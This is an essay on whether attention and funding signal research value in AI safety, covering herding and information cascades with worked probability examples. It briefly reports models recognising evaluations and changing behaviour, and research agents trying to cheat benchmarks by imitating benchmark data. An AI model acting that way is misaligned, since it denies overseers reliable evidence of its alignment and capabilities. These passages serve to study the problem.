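# Attention and Funding as Signals of Which Research Is Worth Doing, and How Herding Distorts Them

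## How researchers and funders choose directions they cannot yet evaluate

Researchers and funders have to decide which work to pursue long before anyone can measure what it will be worth. They decide partly by looking at where others have already put their time and money. Economists and sociologists of science have long asked whether this habit is sound. More recently, so have people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

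Researchers and funders in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, constantly have to choose between directions they cannot yet evaluate. A newcomer with a few years to spend on research, or money to donate, could choose reverse-engineering neural networks, which means taking a trained model apart to find out what its components compute. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on this, and it lists 33 outputs from a single year. The newcomer could instead choose the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would define what it means for two of them, such as a person and an AI, to be aligned. The survey estimates that three researchers work on it. Either direction could turn out to be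 essential or a detour, and the newcomer will probably not find out which for years.

The head counts are rough. The surveyors spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and concede that they mostly catch work on problems ready to be written up as papers. Still, the gap is more than thirty to one, so even considerable errors in the counts would not erase it.

### Some terms

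A research direction is a line of work, with a shared question and method, that people can join, fund or leave. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, is a research direction, and reverse-engineering is a large enough part of it to count as another. The boundaries are loose, and Arb Research, which sorts the field into roughly 70 "research agendas", admits that what holds an agenda together may be similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

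Attention is the observable effort a direction receives: researchers, papers, citations, talk and prizes. The 33 outputs above count as attention. Funding is the money a direction receives, and it needs counting separately because the two may not match. For example, the learning-theoretic agenda has three researchers, but Arb Research names four funders for it.

A private signal is what one person has learned about a direction's value independently of others' choices. For example, a student might spend a summer on a technique and see it fail on a second model, and few other people may ever hear about the failure.

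Marginal value is the good done by the next researcher or dollar, as opposed to the average so far. If fifty people have built a tool that a whole field relies on, their average contribution is high, but the fifty-first person may only fix edge cases. This is an example of diminishing returns, the tendency of each added unit of effort to achieve less than the one before. Returns don't have to fall from the first person, though. Someone joining interpretability finds published tools, benchmarks and plenty of colleagues. The fourth person on the learning-theoretic agenda has much less to draw on, so a fifth or sixth might well achieve more than the fourth did.

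### Two readings of a crowd

If the 100 to 200 people reverse-engineering neural networks each compared the options and chose using something they knew, their number is evidence that the direction is valuable, because it reflects private information that a newcomer could never gather alone. But those people have also spent years on the problems the newcomer would have started with, which is a reason to expect the next entrant to add less.

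A crowded direction can be more promising and also have diminishing returns, so the choice depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a newcomer infers from the crowd that the busy direction is five times as promising as the nearly empty one, meaning that an equally early researcher would get five times as much out of it. If diminishing returns have cut the next person's contribution there to a tenth of an early researcher's, the nearly empty direction is still better by two to one. If the crowd is strong enough evidence to raise the estimate from five to twenty, the busy direction is better by the same margin. A head count can't establish either the difference in promise, which depends on how many of those people chose for themselves, or the drop in returns, which depends on how many good problems are left.

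There is some indirect evidence that ideas nobody else is pursuing tend to be worse. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four research areas, using literature frozen at 2025, and compared the proposals with what the same communities published in 2026. Experts then reviewed proposals and papers blind. The proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, which suggests they were weak directions more than missed opportunities. It isn't clear how far this applies to people. A human researcher who goes off alone may know something that a language model doesn't. Experts may also rate an idea highly partly because their own field is already heading that way.

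Some directions, though, are empty because nobody has offered to work on them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder, says that perhaps most activities that would improve how advanced AI turns out have no significant project behind them. Its main explanation is a shortage of promising applications. Its examples of gaps include policy advice in important but neglected countries and better written specifications of how models should behave. This is a recruitment notice, so Coefficient Giving has a reason to stress the gaps, but it is plausible that a direction can be empty without anyone having considered and rejected it.

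Popular expectations can also shift after a breakthrough. Daniel Filan, one of 17 specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, recalled that many people had once expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. By the time of the interview they expected it to look like a language model, and Filan wondered whether they were repeating the mistake. Even if the newer expectation is right, attention that follows the latest breakthrough partly reflects what happened recently.

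### AI safety and its directions

Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. Others define it more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sets out priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, also covers harms that are already happening, such as AI-assisted cyber attacks and fake sexual images of real people.

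The field has five main directions. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. Evaluations test what models can do and what they tend to do, including whether they deceive. Scalable oversight uses AI systems to check other AI systems where people can no longer do so unaided, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a question. Theoretical work on agents aims at a mathematical account of goals and agency that would hold even for systems nobody has built. Governance covers the laws, standards and institutions around AI. Both surveys leave governance out, although the specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* were most excited about governance research, interpretability and evaluations.

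People in the field disagree about which of these matters because they disagree about what kind of problem alignment is (alignment being the task of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend). *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) calls for ways to turn large amounts of computing power into better honesty, monitoring and instruction-following through repeated experiments, and rejects the view that the field is missing one clever idea. The case for agent theory, as Arb Research summarises it, is that researchers should work out rigorously what an optimising agent is and what it would take for one to be aligned before they design safe systems. Someone who holds the first view has little reason to fund the second kind of work, however many people are doing it.

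### Why the value is hard to observe

Results rarely settle these disputes, because many of the failures that worry people most would come from systems that do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that research on misaligned AI often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, and that nobody has the ground truth to check those forecasts against. Work on detecting deception has a related difficulty, because a researcher must know what the model believes and intends before they can tell whether a detector works.

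A technique can also work well now but fail later, when it is needed. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a 2025 invitation for grant proposals, warns that many methods likely to help with early advanced systems seem likely to break down later, because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers completely. Methods that would keep working probably need fundamental research, which the document notes often takes years or decades to yield anything usable. A direction may therefore produce quick results but have little lasting value, or have no results yet and still be on schedule.

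The field also has no agreed test of success to use in the meantime. Casper and colleagues report that laboratory evaluations predict real-world risk poorly, and that developers keep introducing benchmarks which others then game or saturate. Some models have begun to recognise when they are being tested and to change their behaviour. When the evaluator Apollo Research tested Anthropic's model Claude 4.6, the model frequently voiced suspicions that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment.

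This problem varies across AI safety research. Researchers working on sexual abuse imagery can count incidents, and Casper and colleagues consider the science there fairly mature, with standards and adoption as the bottleneck. The problem is worst for work aimed at systems more capable than today's.

Baig and colleagues ran a small test of whether experts can tell good research from bad before seeing results. A language model wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety research, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them, four to a proposal. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion was not enough by itself, since agreement with researchers outside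 the pair was 49 per cent across all levels of confidence. It was 68 per cent among judgements that a researcher now held with strong confidence, but these made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Agreement reached 77 per cent on a final set of 92 confident judgements in which one proposal beat the other by at least two points out of five.

Experts' confidence that they knew a good proposal when they saw it was informative, but only for a minority of choices. The study may understate what experts can do. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with safety researchers, calculated that each proposal got about ten minutes of reading and discussion, which is too little time for choosing a research programme. On the other hand, judging a proposal for a single project is a much smaller task than judging a whole direction.

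### Who does the choosing

Researchers have a good deal of choice over what they work on, even inside companies. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complaining mildly that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on, and that's that".

Grantmakers shape what people apply for as well as choosing among applications. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its call for proposals, starred its favourites and marked three with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar for them. It said the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of what mattered most. One of the daggered areas was new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, even though Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the call that none of the approaches now under discussion may be sufficient. Perhaps good proposals of that kind are rare, but an applicant choosing between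 topics would still have seen that this one was discouraged. Open Philanthropy was also wary of crowding. Within interpretability, it asked for work beyond sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into separate, nameable features, because that was already the most widely studied approach.

AI companies have their own safety teams, which Arb Research estimates make up under 5 per cent of staff at each of five large developers. These teams' priorities can differ from those of outside researchers and funders. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders and gave the method lower priority. Arb Research's survey for the same year lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the research direction that includes sparse autoencoders, and describes that direction's funders as "everyone, roughly".

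Governments have also joined in. Singapore convened the meeting that led to the Consensus, and the UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million. The fund pools money from AI companies and philanthropic funders, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Researchers and funders can also ask experts directly instead of relying on head counts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) convened more than 20 specialists, had participants in a 14-person workshop score candidate priorities, and selected the top ones by importance and by cost-effectiveness. This at least separates what people think from where they happen to work, though an average rating can still hide the sort of disagreement that Baig and colleagues found.

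Training programmes influence what newcomers learn to work on, and they share people with the other groups that choose research directions. The *Coefficient Giving* page of MATS, a programme for new safety researchers, describes a stream mentored by Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Trainees assess possible grants for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and may draft part of a future call for proposals. Baig and colleagues recruited their ten judges from MATS and one other research centre. If a trainee, a mentor and a grantmaker from this circle all favour the same direction, a newcomer who treats these as three independent opinions may be counting the same opinion more than once.

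## Why attention is a cheap signal of value, and how much it tells

The crowd's choices can be informative even if a newcomer mistakes one shared opinion for three independent ones. The case for treating attention as evidence of value rests on four premises: people who choose a research direction know something about it, their choices reflect what they know, they did not all learn it from the same source, and counting them takes far less effort than evaluating their work. There is a serious objection to each premise.

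### The premises and the objections to them

Someone who has spent two years on a method has usually seen where it fails, which an outsider can't learn from the published papers. But even this knowledge may be a poor guide to value. The ten safety researchers whom Baig and colleagues recruited for *TASTE* agreed about research proposals only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed them. Agreement this low is still compatible with some knowledge. Two judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will both be right on 36 per cent of questions and both wrong on 16 per cent, so they agree on only 52 per cent. People who know a little would therefore agree about as often as these researchers did, but so would people who know nothing, and the test was too small to tell the two apart.

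Researchers' choices of what to work on are arguably better evidence of what they believe than their stated opinions, because a researcher who joins a direction gives up years they could have spent on other work. But people also join directions for the jobs or colleagues, or because the papers are easier to publish, so a well-funded direction can fill up with people who privately think something else matters more.

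Researchers' knowledge is at least partly independent, since they run different experiments on different systems, but they also read the same papers, learn from the same few mentors and watch one another. In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those before them, so an observer learns nothing more from the later choices than from the first few.

Evaluating research properly is expensive. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of €250 million for measuring the quality and impact of just part of the UK's research output without relying on citation counts. Arb Research's survey of AI safety took about 140 hours, at around two hours for each of roughly 70 entries, and anyone can now read it for free. Measuring attention still takes more work than it seems to, because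 someone first has to decide who counts as working on what. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (Klavans and Boyack, 2017) describes how many topics in what is now graphene research began as work on graphite or carbon nanotubes, and switched to graphene once it became available as a material. An early count of graphene researchers would have missed many of the people who were about to join them.

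### Ten researchers and one direction

Suppose ten researchers each judge whether a research direction is worth pursuing. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, whether the direction is good or bad, and nobody consults anyone else. Seven favour it and three don't.

A favourable verdict is 1.5 times as likely if the direction is good as if it is bad, because 0.6 divided by 0.4 is 1.5. An unfavourable verdict shifts the odds by the same factor the other way. The three against therefore cancel three of those in favour, which leaves four:

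$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{3}=1.5^{4}\approx 5.06$$

A newcomer who began with even odds should now think the odds are about 5 to 1, a probability of about 84 per cent. That is a lot to learn from ten people who are each only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If each were right 55 per cent of the time, the same vote would raise the probability to only 69 per cent.

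Only the gap between the two sides matters in this calculation, so a vote of 52 to 48 among such researchers also gives 84 per cent. Real head counts usually leave out the people who considered a direction and went elsewhere. If there were 13 of them instead of three, the probability that the direction is good would fall to about 8 per cent, but a survey would still list the same seven people working on it.

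Some of the seven may also have relied on the same source, such as a supervisor's opinion or an influential paper, and added no judgement of their own. If that source is right 60 per cent of the time, like everyone else, together they provide only as much evidence as one person judging independently.

| Supporters who share one source | Independent verdicts, for and against | Probability that the direction is good |
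|---|---|---|
| None | 7 to 3 | 84% |
| 2 | 6 to 3 | 77% |
| 3 | 5 to 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 4 to 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 3 to 3 | 50% |
| All 7 | 1 to 3 | 31% |

If five of the seven supporters share a source, the majority is no evidence either way. If all seven share it, the majority is evidence against the direction. A simple head count is seven to three in every row. If the five follow a more reliable source, a person who is right 80 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 73 per cent. Following such a person may have been sensible, but an observer should still count the five as one supporter.

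### How closely attention follows value

Nobody has a measure of the value of research, so researchers have compared attention with things they can measure, such as money, influence on readers and the accuracy of published findings.

Klavans and Boyack used citations to sort more than 58 million documents into 91,726 topics, scored each topic's prominence (its visibility and momentum), and assigned over $203 billion of project funding to the topics. Prominence explained over a third of the variance in topics' funding, both current and future. Highly prominent topics also received far more money per researcher.

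This is a respectable prediction, but only of funding. Klavans and Boyack define demand for a topic as the funding it receives, which they concede is a crude and incomplete measure. By that definition, a topic that every funder overrates is in high demand. Their result would look the same whether funders were recognising good topics or just paying for topics they had heard of. Prominent topics also offer more money per researcher, which gives researchers a reason to join them whatever they think of the topic, and this weakens the premise that their choices reflect what they know.

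They also estimate that a mature research community has about 100 members. By that standard, the 100 to 200 people who reverse-engineer neural networks would form one or two communities of ordinary size, so the direction is crowded only compared with the rest of AI safety.

Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 of their citations, chosen at random, and how much each cited paper had influenced them. In 54 per cent of cases, the paper had influenced the author little or not at all. Authors also cite papers to give context, to criticise, or to borrow the authority of a well-known name.

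A citation to one of the most highly cited papers was two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence as a citation to a less-cited paper. A paper with 1,000 citations has therefore probably influenced more than ten times as many people as a paper with 100.

The citation count itself seems to be part of the reason. In an experiment within the survey, showing authors that a paper had few citations lowered their opinion of its quality, and authors read papers more superficially when they thought them poor. So a good paper that gets few citations at first may never get the careful reading that would reveal its merits. A high count is good evidence that a paper influenced people, but weaker evidence that it deserved to. The survey also relied on authors' own reports, and some may prefer to name a famous influence over an obscure one.

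Researchers who expect others to judge them by citations may choose their topics to attract more of them. *A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2018) models this choice. Each researcher writes one paper, on topic X or topic Y, and knows how valuable their work on each would be. Later researchers cite only papers on their own topic, so a paper's expected citations in each period equal its value multiplied by the share of researchers then working on its topic. Some researchers, whom Olszewski calls partisan, choose the topic on which their work would be more valuable, and the rest, who are strategic, choose the one that will bring them more citations.

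In one of Olszewski's examples, half the researchers are strategic and two-thirds of all researchers would do better work on X, so ideally two-thirds would work on X. But papers on X have more potential citers, so some strategic researchers who would do better work on Y switch to X, which makes X more rewarding still. The split settles at 75 per cent on X and 25 per cent on Y. At that point, a strategic researcher chooses Y only if their work there would be more than three times as valuable as their work on X, and half of the strategic researchers better suited to Y end up on X.

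This is also why better papers need not collect more citations. If a paper on X has a value of 1 and a paper on Y has a value of 2, the paper on X can still expect 0.75 citations in each period and the paper on Y only 0.5. X did suit more people, so the head count in this example ranks the topics correctly, but it shows a gap of three to one when the true gap is two to one.

Olszewski argues that the distortion tends to be worse in fields where talent is general, because someone about equally good at both topics gives up little by switching. That may describe much of empirical AI safety, where the same machine-learning skills are useful in several directions. Strategic researchers also switch to a topic as soon as they expect a breakthrough there, and more papers may arrive at that point than when the breakthrough comes. A sudden rush into a direction may therefore mean only that people expect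 others to follow. The model leaves out the wish to be first in an unexplored area, which would draw some people away from popular topics, and Olszewski presents many of the results more as food for thought than as definite answers.

Popular directions may also produce less reliable findings. *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research* (Pfeiffer and Hoffmann, 2009) compared published statements about which proteins interact with the results of high-throughput experiments, which test many possible interactions at once. Individual statements about more popular proteins were wrong more often. The overall evidence on an interaction also became more distorted when many groups tested it independently.

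Independent tests improve the evidence, as they did in the example of the ten researchers, only if readers also see the tests that found nothing. Otherwise, they can make it worse. Suppose twenty laboratories test for an interaction that doesn't exist, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them gets a positive result is 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single laboratory, and journals are more likely to publish that result than the other laboratories' null results.

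*Popular Fields Less Accurate*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, generalizes from this finding and argues that academic work is more reliable when few people are paying attention to it. One study of proteins is weak evidence for such a broad claim. A protein may also be popular because it matters in disease, so a research direction can have a less reliable literature and still be more valuable. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann's result is a better reason to distrust a single striking finding in a crowded direction than to avoid the direction.

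### What direct judgement costs, and how accurate it is

The alternative to counting is to read the work and judge it. In *TASTE*, four researchers each spent 90 minutes alone and another 60 in discussion on every batch of 15 proposals, or about 90 hours of expert time for all 135. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, the judging in *TASTE* would cost about $13,500, or $100 a proposal, even though the judgments were hurried.

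Baig and colleagues used their final 92 confident judgements as a benchmark for language models, with the 77 per cent agreement among researchers as the human score. That score measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which did better. Somebody had a strong view on every pair in the benchmark, so researchers would presumably agree less often on ordinary pairs.

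Language models cost far less to consult, but they did worse. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, also scored within that range.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the models had not. When a reader pointed this out, Baig and colleagues replied that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

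If these percentages measured accuracy, a judge who scored 60 per cent would count as one more vote in the example of the ten researchers, and a judge who scored 77 per cent would count as about three. Asking the same model ten times would not add ten votes, because the model would probably repeat most of its mistakes.

Models do much better once somebody has chosen the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently their experiments solved it. For the same score, the best model needed less than half the computing power that the best human expert did, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A newcomer choosing a direction needs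 help picking the question, which is where models are weakest.

Some tests of research judgement also treat attention as the right answer. *TastyBench* scores models on predicting how quickly papers gain citations. The models did badly, though the test's developers suspect that citations are a flawed proxy. *IdeaTaste* scores proposals by how closely they match what research communities went on to publish. A model that did well on either test would be good at predicting what the crowd will do, so its advice would largely repeat the crowd's opinion.

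### Trying ideas instead of judging them

If trying an idea takes little enough time and computing power, nobody has to predict whether it will work. Chen and colleagues tested this with AI agents on ten failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests). For each failure, five agents searched the literature, proposed ways to train the problem out of a small model, and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They shared results and continued for up to 48 hours. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden to check that the gains were real. The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved on the hidden benchmark in every case, and still worked on models up to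 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the ability to make that many attempts could replace attention as a guide, because there is little need to ask which methods are popular when testing them all costs so little. An agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the chips, so a full run with five agents costs just under $1,000, while one researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200.

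Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own starting point in another 30. The human ideas did not help. This suggests that an experienced researcher's sense of which method is promising adds little when a benchmark can test the method in half an hour. Human ideas may still have helped in both sets of runs, since all the agents had read the same literature, most of it presumably written by people.

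The results are also only as reliable as the benchmarks. Agents tried to cheat in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs that Chen and colleagues monitored, for example by building training data that imitated a benchmark. When agents worked on a single benchmark, their gains did not generalise, so each failure needed several benchmarks.

That requirement is hard to meet in neglected directions, because researchers are unlikely to build several good benchmarks for a problem that hardly anyone works on. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that many people already study. Agents can therefore replace attention as a guide to methods within an established direction, but they can't yet help much with choosing the direction. frmsaul (2026) similarly argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that even if AI takes over all the safety work that produces a score, people will still have to decide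 which scores are worth raising. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a score at all.

Cheap agents may even make attention harder to interpret. The agents wrote a short paper for every method they tried. If many papers like these enter the literature, the number of outputs will partly measure how much computing power people bought. The number of people working in a direction should be a more reliable signal, because each person who joins still gives up the chance to work on something else.

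## Herding: how copying others empties the signal

If a researcher joins a direction only because others have, their choice adds no evidence that the direction is worth pursuing, even if they gave up years of other work to join. This can happen without laziness or a wish to fit in. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently model sensible people who choose in turn and can see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. Banerjee's examples include academics who work on a topic because it is currently "hot".

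### Three researchers and a cascade

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to join a research direction, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal, such as the result of a small pilot experiment, that is right 60 per cent of the time. They can see earlier decisions but not earlier signals, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research that followed the 1992 papers, calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

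Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it, and her decision reveals it to everyone. If she joins and Bob's signal is also favourable, he joins too. If his signal is unfavourable, it cancels hers, and he tosses a coin. Bob's joining is weaker evidence than Ann's, because he may have joined because of a coin toss.

Carol has now seen two people join. If the direction is good, the chance of this is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.48. If it is bad, the chance is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.28. What she has seen is thus about 1.71 times as likely if the direction is good. If her own signal is unfavourable, the odds become

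$$\frac{0.48}{0.28}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 1.14$$

which is a probability of about 53 per cent that the direction is good. So Carol joins even though her own experiment went badly, and she is right to, given what she can see.

Dan, who comes next, can work out that Carol would have joined whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was in, so he joins too, and so does everyone after him. This is an information cascade. If Ann and Bob had both stayed out, everyone else would have stayed out for the same reason. If only one of them had joined, their choices would have cancelled out, and Carol would have relied on her own signal, as Ann did.

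The long-run chance of a wrong cascade follows from the same numbers. When the direction is good, Ann and Bob both join 48 per cent of the time, both stay out 28 per cent of the time, and split the other 24 per cent. A split only restarts the process with the next two people, so it can be left out:

$$P(\text{wrong cascade})=\frac{0.28}{0.48+0.28}\approx 0.37$$

Cascades also start early. The chance that the two people in each of the first five pairs choose differently is less than one in a thousand, so a cascade has almost certainly begun by the eleventh person.

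A long line of researchers therefore settles on the right answer about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for one person working alone. If 101 researchers pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for more and less reliable signals, using the general formula in the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues.

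| Accuracy of one researcher | Chance that a long cascade is right | Chance that a majority of 101 pooled signals is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | over 99.9% |

In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that seeing other people's choices always yields less than half the improvement that seeing their evidence would. When each person's evidence is right 60 per cent of the time, the share is only about 8 per cent.

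### How little a hundred followers know

After a hundred people have joined a cascade, the odds that the direction is good are still 1.71 to 1, just as they were after Bob. In the earlier example of ten independent researchers, each favourable verdict multiplied the odds by 1.5, so two multiplied them by 2.25. The choices of all hundred people are therefore stronger evidence than one independent favourable verdict but weaker evidence than two.

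The outcome also depends heavily on who goes first. In one of Banerjee's examples, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, and everyone knows that restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine have private signals in favour of B, but the hundredth has a signal in favour of A and arrives first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so the second person chooses A for its slight general advantage, and everyone else ends up there too. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have seen the disagreement and gone to B, and so would everyone after them. Banerjee calls this harm to later people the herd externality. The second person loses nothing by joining the herd, so they have no reason to avoid causing it.

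Research offers more than two options, and Banerjee's main model has a continuous range of them, only one of which works. Some people have a signal pointing to one option, and the rest have none and copy somebody. Suppose half the people have a signal and half of those signals are correct, so a quarter of the population has a correct signal. Banerjee's formula gives a one in three chance that nobody ever chooses the right option, however large the population is. If everyone had chosen independently, somebody would almost certainly have chosen it.

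A slightly better-informed leader can make the field less accurate. If Ann is right 61 per cent of the time and everyone else 60 per cent, Bob should follow her even when his own signal disagrees. The cascade now starts with Bob, so the field relies on Ann's signal alone and is right 61 per cent of the time instead of 63. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old precaution against this. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that junior judges committed themselves before they knew what their elders thought.

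Banerjee similarly suggests stopping the first few people from seeing one another's choices. If the first 21 researchers in the example above chose independently, their majority choice would be right about 83 per cent of the time, and everyone after them could start from that count. The accuracy of the 21 would fall from at most 63 per cent to 60, but the accuracy of those who followed would rise by about 20 percentage points. A funder could do much the same by collecting reviewers' scores before letting them talk to one another.

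### Why cascades break

A cascade contains so little information that a little more can end it, and in the model a direction with a hundred followers is as easy to upset as one with two. Suppose that after a hundred people have joined, someone publishes an unfavourable result that is as reliable as one private signal. The odds fall from 1.71 to 1.14, and an unfavourable private signal would lower them to 0.76, so the next person has to consult their own evidence again. Even a published result that is right only 54 per cent of the time would be enough.

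Bikhchandani and colleagues think tonsillectomy may have been a cascade. For decades surgeons more or less routinely removed the tonsils of millions of children, without controlled studies to support it. In 1938 some parts of England had three times the national rate and others had half, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. In the late 1960s and 1970s the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. We would expect differences this large between similar populations if each region's doctors had followed a few early colleagues. But they don't prove a cascade, because doctors trained at the same hospital would also share habits.

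Real research differs from the model in ways that should make pure cascades less common. Scientists publish their reasons as well as their choices, which makes some private signals public, although the results of failed pilot experiments often stay private. People can also show how strongly they believe something. In the 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades don't form if every small change in a person's evidence changes their visible choice a little. Someone who commits all their time to a direction shows more confidence in it than someone who commits a tenth. The size of a grant should therefore be more informative than a yes or no, while a doctoral student choosing a thesis topic has little room to show doubt.

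Overconfidence also helps. If Bob slightly overrates his own judgement, he follows his signal instead of tossing a coin, so Carol and everyone after her learn what his signal was. A few researchers who trust their own hunches too much may therefore improve their field's choices, even though their own may be worse.

### Crowds that are not cascades

A crowded direction isn't necessarily a cascade, and the other explanations have different implications for a newcomer.

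When everyone makes the same choice, they may simply have responded to the same good evidence. If people in the model could see each other's signals, they would also all end up making the same choice, but it would almost always be the right one. An observer who sees only the final head count can't tell this from herding. The experiments described below separate the two by testing what people choose when they can't see the count.

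People may also copy to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers who worry about how the job market sees them may imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. In their argument, able managers tend to notice the same truth while poor ones make different mistakes, so a manager who agrees with a colleague looks more able. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a published comment, show that this kind of herding doesn't depend on able people's signals being correlated, so it may arise more widely than Scharfstein and Stein thought. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them. Likewise, a researcher has less to explain when a popular project fails, because many others chose it too. Carol sincerely believes that the crowd is probably right, but a researcher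 protecting a reputation may privately think it is wrong, so an anonymous survey could reveal reputational copying but not a cascade.

Some people join a popular direction for its tools, reviewers and jobs, whatever they think of its value. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this sort of crowd becomes more stable as it grows, because each new member gives the others more reason to stay. If a modest negative result scatters a crowd, it was therefore probably a cascade. If the crowd stays, either its members have better evidence than the new result, or they are staying for the tools and jobs. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025 could in principle serve as such a test, but counting outputs from the same year is too early a measure, because much of that work would already have been under way.

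Finally, people may follow a consensus that doesn't exist. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and predicted what share of their colleagues would agree.

| Statement | Actual agreement | Predicted agreement |
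|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on optimising performance on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should give more priority to insights from fields such as linguistics and cognitive science | 82% | 53% |

A young researcher who thought benchmarks received too much effort would have underestimated how many colleagues agreed, and might have worked on benchmarks anyway to get past reviewers. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions of colleagues' views had the largest average error of any group, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

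The survey reached 327 people in its target group, about 5 per cent of the total. Americans were overrepresented, three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, and many came through Twitter. These biases probably don't explain the whole gap between the predicted and actual answers. Among respondents in industry, 68 per cent wanted more attention to neighbouring fields, which is lower than the figure for academics but still well above the prediction. Michael and colleagues suggest another reason so little of that work was happening. Researchers may have wanted insights from linguistics without knowing how to get useful ones, in which case the work was hard to do rather than unfairly unpopular.

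The survey predates the release of ChatGPT. Language models have improved enormously since then, largely through scaling, and the view that only 17 per cent held looks much better now. A newcomer in 2022 who corrected a false impression of colleagues' views would have learned what the field believed but not whether it was right, and on scaling the imagined consensus may have been the better guide.

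### Measuring the effect of other people's choices

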